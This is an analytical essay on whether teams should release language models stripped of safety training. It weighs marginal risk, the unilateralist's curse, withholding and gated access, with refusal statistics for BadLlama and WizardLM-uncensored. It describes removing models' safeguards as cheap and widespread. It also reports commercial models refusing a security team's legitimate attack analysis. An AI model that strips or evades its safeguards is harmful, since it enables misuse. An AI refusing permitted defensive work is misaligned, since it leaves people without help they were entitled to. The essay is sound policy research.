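In late April 2026, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that such software was readily available on "kind of the black market" and that people could use it to destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction. The models were easy to get, as he said, but WNYC's copy of the NPR story points out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets. The demonstration did not test whether the models' answers would help someone build a weapon.

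Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, was more worried about encouragement than information. He described abliterated models responding enthusiastically to a bomb plot, and feared the effect on someone who had nobody else to talk to. This danger exists even if the model provides nothing that a search engine couldn't find. It is plausible, but NPR's report describes no case of it involving an abliterated model.

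Weidmann, Heretic's developer, told NPR that AI models are tools for processing and retrieving information, much like search engines, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. He objected to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable and said this created a "stifling intellectual climate". He also argued that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they would stay in power permanently.

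The search engine comparison works best for questions whose answers are already easy to find. It doesn't answer Hunter's concern, since a search engine doesn't praise a user's plan, and it fits less well as models learn to carry out tasks, not just describe them. Weidmann's point about power is stronger, since AI companies do keep uncensored models for their own use. Hunter himself said that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack, and Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said such models could help catch criminals. But gated access could meet those needs, as it could have for Jinx. Weidmann's case for giving the models to everyone rests on distrust of whoever would control access, and it would apply equally to a far more dangerous model. In May 2026, he was working to keep Heretic available in case hosts began taking abliterated models down.

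## Whether withholding still reduces risk

Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that rarely refuse anything, so a research team that withholds another similar model may not be protecting anyone. Withholding it prevents direct misuse only if it would let someone do more harm than they could with models already available to download.

### The comparison a team should make

For each kind of person likely to misuse the model, a team can estimate the chance that they would use it and how much more harm they could do with it than with the best alternative open to them. Multiplying the two, and adding up the results, gives the marginal risk of release:

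marginal risk = sum over misusers of [chance of using the team's model × (harm with it − harm with the best alternative)]

The team then weighs that total against the research value it would lose by withholding. The best alternative to the team's model varies from person to person. A skilled engineer might remove a model's safety training at home, while a beginner might download an uncensored variant that runs on a laptop. Someone who acts only because the team's model is convenient may have no alternative at all. The total covers only direct misuse, so the team needs a separate total for misuse through replication, with the method, data or code in place of the model.

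Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind the subtraction in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask analysts to name the attackers and their resources, and to describe the risks and defences that exist without open models. Analysts should then show what risk open models add, consider how defences could adapt, and state their assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including the influenza hackathon.

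They also judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. That judgment dates from February 2024, and open-weight models have since become much better at security work. They judged the risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models were already public, but once someone had fine-tuned one for this purpose and published it, people without expertise could use it. A language model stripped of its safety training could likewise add risk, even when the original is public, by saving people the work of removing the training themselves.

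Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot settle a release decision, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or include the downsides of not releasing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, had already compared how publication helps attackers and defenders. They ask whether each side would get the knowledge without publication, and whether each side could use it. For defenders, they also ask whether a fix exists and how hard it would be to spread.

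Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what a team releases. A new insight helps strong researchers, code helps people who could not write it from the paper, and weights help those who cannot afford the training. Removing refusals now costs a few dollars, so published weights mostly help people who can't or won't do the work themselves.

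Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds time to the comparison. In this model, each group without access waits a random time for an adequate substitute. If substitutes arrive at a rate of λ per year, the chance that a group still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing a model of usefulness q therefore adds this much to what the group can expect to have by then:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

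Commey's illustrative rates for finding substitutes are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, release would add 39% of q for these attackers and 50% for defenders. Casual misusers would hardly look for a substitute, so release would add almost all of q for them. Restricting a model can therefore hold back defenders more than the most capable attackers, while still stopping many casual misusers.

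Commey chose these rates to show how the model works, and they are not measurements. The paper lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how many attackers would act only because access was easy and how much harm they would do. The number of such attackers matters most for models stripped of safety training, because their main advantage to someone who wants to misuse them is convenience.

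### BadLlama and its best public rival

The AdvBench results for BadLlama and WizardLM-uncensored show how much the choice of alternative matters. Gade and colleagues reported percentages, which correspond to these refusal counts out of 520 instructions.

| Attempts allowed | BadLlama | WizardLM-uncensored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 11 | 69 | 58 |
| Two | 2 | 26 | 24 |
| Three | 0 | 11 | 11 |

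BadLlama accepted 58 more instructions than WizardLM-uncensored on the first attempt but only 11 more after three attempts, so asking again closed about four-fifths of the gap. The change looks much larger when BadLlama is compared with the original Llama 2-Chat, which refused 515 instructions on the first attempt.

Retrying did not close the gap completely. WizardLM-uncensored refused 11 instructions three times in a row. If it had refused at random, with the same chance each time, it would have done so for only about one, so some of its refusals were persistent. On those 11 instructions, about 2% of the test, BadLlama offered something that two retries of the public model did not, although rewording the request might have worked.

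Refusal rates do not measure harm. A model that accepts every request but answers badly may be less dangerous than one that refuses half of them and answers the rest expertly. AdvBench also counts every instruction equally, however serious it is.

The helpfulness ratings are a closer measure of what a misuser would gain. WizardLM-uncensored scored about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and BadLlama scored somewhere between 0.5 and 1. If BadLlama scored 0.75, releasing it would have added about 0.75 for someone whose only other option was the original model, which scored close to zero. But anyone with the hardware to run BadLlama could also run WizardLM-uncensored, which was the same size and free to download, so the gain for them would have been about 0.25.

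The gain from a release would have been smaller still for someone who could run a larger model, because a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 without safeguards was already public. Someone who could remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat themselves would have gained little except time.

Asking WizardLM-uncensored again might not have produced answers as helpful as BadLlama's. The rater scored only one answer to each question, so the study does not show whether it would. An expert could pick the best of several answers, but a beginner might not recognise it. BadLlama's marginal risk therefore probably came more from better answers than from fewer refusals.

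To convert 0.25 into an amount of harm, researchers would need to know what people would do with the better answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without language models, from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimating what the models add. Researchers have some historical figures for fraud, but very few for misuse of models stripped of safety training.

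The seriousness of the harm also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A stripped model much better than other models at writing rude messages may matter less than one slightly better at helping someone start an epidemic.

### When withholding protects more

Withholding is most useful in the first days after a developer releases a model, before others have removed its refusals. A good public version of Llama 3 70B without refusals took about 20 days to appear. If the average wait in Commey's model were 20 days, the chance that no equivalent version was public would be 37% after 20 days and 5% after 60. One case can't establish an average, but a team that waits two months to publish will usually add much less risk than one that publishes on the first day.

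A model's size can extend this period. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Commey notes that the company recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI processors). Few hobbyists could edit and test such a model.

Few hobbyists could run Kimi K3 either, which limits direct misuse of a copy with its refusals removed. But a commercial service could host that copy and sell access to people with ordinary computers. If the team released it, the service wouldn't have to remove the refusals itself, and the copy could reach casual users who would never have downloaded the files.

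A team may also have removed the refusals unusually well. Many public variants still refuse some requests or have lost some general ability, so releasing a carefully made version can add risk even when dozens of others exist. To find out whether it would, the team has to give its model and the best public variant the same tasks and compare the quality of their answers. None of the teams that withheld models after BadLlama published such a comparison.

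The case for withholding is strongest for models that have learned dangerous specialist skills, such as OpenAI's version of gpt-oss with extra biology training. An uncensored general model is no substitute for one of these, and reproducing one takes data and expertise that a command-line tool for removing refusals cannot supply. Kapoor and colleagues drew a similar distinction for sexual images. They thought it was too late to stop general image models from spreading, but still feasible and worthwhile to act against versions made specifically for abuse.

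### When withholding protects less

Withholding a model stripped of its safety training prevents almost no direct misuse if an equally good one is already public and just as easy to use. The public model also has to suit the same users. Someone with only a laptop can't run a large uncensored model, and a model that answers badly in French is a poor alternative for a French speaker.

Publishing a cheap method has much the same effect as releasing the stripped model, at least for people who can follow it. But teams can easily underestimate how much a small amount of work deters people, as Neel Nanda did with abliteration. Commey argues that a safeguard experts can remove still stops some casual users. Releasing a stripped model with simple instructions lets those users avoid the safeguard.

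A team that publishes only the full-size weights cannot keep them inconvenient for long, because other people will probably post compressed copies.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that comparing a model with its alternatives on release day does not settle how much harm it could do later. Someone might give a chatbot without safety training new tools or combine it with another model. This is a reason to consider foreseeable modifications before publishing, because the team cannot withdraw the weights afterwards.

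### One willing releaser

In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Shevlane and Dafoe report that two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version to show that partial release was futile. OpenAI's delay could keep such a model from the public only if everyone else who could build one also withheld it.

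Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a form of this problem in which everybody means well. Each of N people judges independently whether an action would do more good than harm, and each judgement contains some random error. Suppose the action would in fact be harmful, and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them acts is:

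P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person independently has a 16% chance of acting, the chance that at least one of four people acts is about half. The person who acts is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits.

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original uncensored model. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of publishing an equivalent of a particular team's model, the chance that at least one would do so would be 65%. At one in 100, it would be almost certain. These accounts do not fit the assumptions closely, because their owners influence each other and may care about things other than the common good. But the calculation shows why one team cannot keep an ordinary stripped model scarce by withholding its own.

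By the same formula, withholding a model may reduce risk when few teams could make an equivalent. If only three teams could make a specialist model and each had a 16% chance of releasing it, the chance of at least one release would be 41%. If one team decided against releasing it, the chance would fall to 29%. With 1,055 possible releasers, one fewer makes no visible difference. A team should therefore consider how many others could and would make something equivalent.

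Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who can each act alone do so less often, so that the group does not act too readily. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, but if any of four people could act, each should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero. A researcher who is less worried about a release than most informed colleagues should treat their doubts as evidence of having misjudged it.

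People can also agree to let a group decide. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the following year they agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California. Scientific journals later agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. A research team's position is closer to these cases than to a vote among everyone on Hugging Face, because the people involved shared a profession and had some influence over each other.

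One objection is that progress often depends on people who defy their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential. They accept that conformity can make matters worse where people are already too cautious. AI research heavily rewards publication, so researchers seem unlikely to be too cautious in general, though those in some safety organisations may be.

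The unilateralist's curse is a reason to consult others before being the first to publish a model. It gives no reason to withhold a model once an equivalent is public, because the release that others hoped to prevent has already happened.

### The argument from precedent

A team that thinks its own model adds little risk might still worry about encouraging a habit of release. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the argument that someone else will publish soon, and even the argument that their paper adds little to existing work. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every team considered only its own small contribution, the field could publish something dangerous without anyone choosing to.

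A similar danger arises when developers judge each new model against the last. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that small increases in risk could add up to a large one. If each of ten releases were 5% more helpful to criminals than the one before, no single step would look alarming, but the last model would be 63% more helpful than the starting point. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies do not share a baseline, so a claim of low marginal risk can mean different things at different companies.

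Most research teams that remove a model's safety training add less to the increasing risk than the model's developer does. Removing refusals makes the model's existing abilities easier to use, but those abilities came with the original weights. A ban on these research models would not address the main source of increasing risk. This argument fails when the team has added specialist training, because that can make the available models more capable.

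Ignoring public alternatives altogether also has a drawback, because a team would have to keep a model from other researchers even if anyone could download a better one, and this would prevent no harm. A reasonable compromise is to count equivalent models that are already public and disregard those that someone might publish later. Disregarding later releases would prevent two teams from each justifying a release by predicting the other's, a problem that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises for companies. Teams would also need an absolute limit on dangerous ability, above which they would not release a model however many similar ones existed.

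Gade and colleagues wanted developers to think harder before publishing weights, so publishing BadLlama would have invited the reply that they did not believe their own warning. Withholding it supported their argument, even if releasing it would have added little risk. But if a team calls every small release dangerous, fewer people may listen when it has a model that poses a serious risk.

### Who should decide

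A research team that publishes a model with its safety training removed imposes some risk on people who had no say in the decision. This argument from legitimacy applies even if the team estimated the risk correctly. Shevlane and Dafoe call for publication rules that come from a legitimate process, so that the field doesn't depend on each laboratory's own judgment.

Withholding a model also means deciding for other people who may study it. Kapoor and colleagues say one benefit of open models is that more people can decide what a model should and should not do, and they object to closed developers deciding this alone. A small safety group that withholds a model without its safety training has a similar kind of power, though over a much less important product.

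Letting everyone vote would not solve the problem, because people disagree about who counts as "everyone". Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those capable of an action may be biased towards it, because people who disapprove may never have acquired the ability. Makers of uncensored models are an example of such a group. A vote among AI safety researchers could be biased in the opposite direction.

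A small review panel with outside members is more practical. It could include a specialist in the relevant harm, someone who would use the model for research and someone with no stake in the paper. Its authority would be limited, but it could catch a careless release or an unnecessary restriction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends basing decisions about open weights on demonstrated safety and the risks in context, instead of "ideology or precedent". A panel could do this only if the team had compared its model with what was already public.

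### What secrecy costs

The first drawback of withholding is that other researchers cannot replicate a surprising result if they have neither the model nor enough detail to make it. They may also need the training data, because different data can produce a model that behaves differently. Kapoor and colleagues add that reproducibility depends on continued access to a specific model, and that researchers need weights for much work on security and on how models work internally.

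Some research also needs a model that doesn't refuse. Kapoor and colleagues mention a 2022 project that used a language model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including when they are abusive. A model that refused to write abusive text would have made the simulation misleading.

Withholding can also slow down defence. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, and the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. According to Commey, those models refused requests that contained real attack commands. The team finished the work by running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events without sending the evidence to an outside company.

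The incident shows that defenders benefit from a model they control, but it is only weak support for publishing models with their safety training removed. The defenders used GLM 5.2, and nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that anyone had to remove its refusals. Commey also cautions that nobody tested how often the commercial models would refuse, or how long it would take to get an exception.

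How much publication helps defenders depends on what they can do with the findings. A software company can fix a flaw and send the update to all its customers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are much harder to change. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse overall in a significant share of cases. Findings about models stripped of their safety training can help mainly with future releases.

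As with risk, the research value lost by withholding weights is only what public weights would allow beyond the best alternative, such as gated access or following the published method. When a model is cheap to reproduce, withholding its weights loses little research value and prevents little risk, so the low cost does not by itself justify publishing them.

When a model is hard to reproduce, outsiders lose more if it is withheld and misusers gain more if it is released, because neither group can make its own copy. Controlled sharing is most valuable in these cases.

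### Gated access as a compromise

A team has several options between publishing a model and keeping it entirely private.

| Arrangement | Who could misuse the model | What other researchers can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Anyone able to run it, directly or through a host | Study and modify everything | The team cannot withdraw it |
| Gated weights | Approved users and anyone they share it with | Study and modify everything | One leak makes it public |
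| Testing on the team's computers | Approved users, while the team can watch and stop them | Run tests, and study internals if the team allows it | The team pays for it and controls it |
| Weights withheld | The team, or someone who steals the files | Use the published results and method | Nobody can check that exact model |

Restricting access to model weights has had mixed results. Grover's developers, who designed the 2019 model to imitate fake news, gave the weights of its larger versions to researchers who asked by email, then made them public several months later. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the weights soon spread beyond approved users. Kapoor and colleagues cite this leak as evidence that such restrictions are difficult to enforce. A small team sharing weights with a dozen careful recipients might be better able to prevent a leak, since thousands of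 people wanted Meta's model.

A gate is sometimes supposed to give defenders a head start. Commey calculates the chance that they will have protection in place before attackers find a substitute. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and substitutes arrive at a rate of λ, that chance can never exceed:

μ / (μ + λ)

Suppose approved researchers needed six months on average to build a defence, while a public equivalent of the restricted model appeared in 20 days. The researchers would finish first only about 10% of the time, however long access to the original stayed restricted. Giving them a head start is therefore a poor reason to restrict access to an ordinary model whose safety training has been removed. It is a better reason to restrict access to a specialist model that others might take years to copy.

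*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that independent bodies decide who can use a model, with stricter conditions for more dangerous models. Simple educational models would be open to everyone, researchers would register to use more capable ones, and the weights of the most capable would not be public. Small teams would no longer have to vet people who ask for access. But the proposal puts the tightest limits on models whose safeguards can demonstrably be removed. Since 2023, studies have shown this for nearly every open-weight model they tested, so the rule would do little to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

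Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of an original model is weak evidence about the versions people make from it. A panel considering a model stripped of its safety training should therefore look at that model's own results, including any new skills, rather than rely on the developer's report about the original.

Sharing a model's weights only with approved applicants suits interpretability research. Letting applicants test the model on the team's own computers suits most other checks and is safer if the model has dangerous specialist skills. Either way, the team should publish who can apply and how it decides. Palisade did not do this when it offered its models on request.

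The team should also say when it will reconsider its decision. Commey recommends that developers review a release decision when new weights appear elsewhere or running costs fall sharply. For a research team, the obvious time is when a public model refuses as rarely as its own and gives harmful answers of the same quality. Restricting access after that would slow researchers down and protect very few people.
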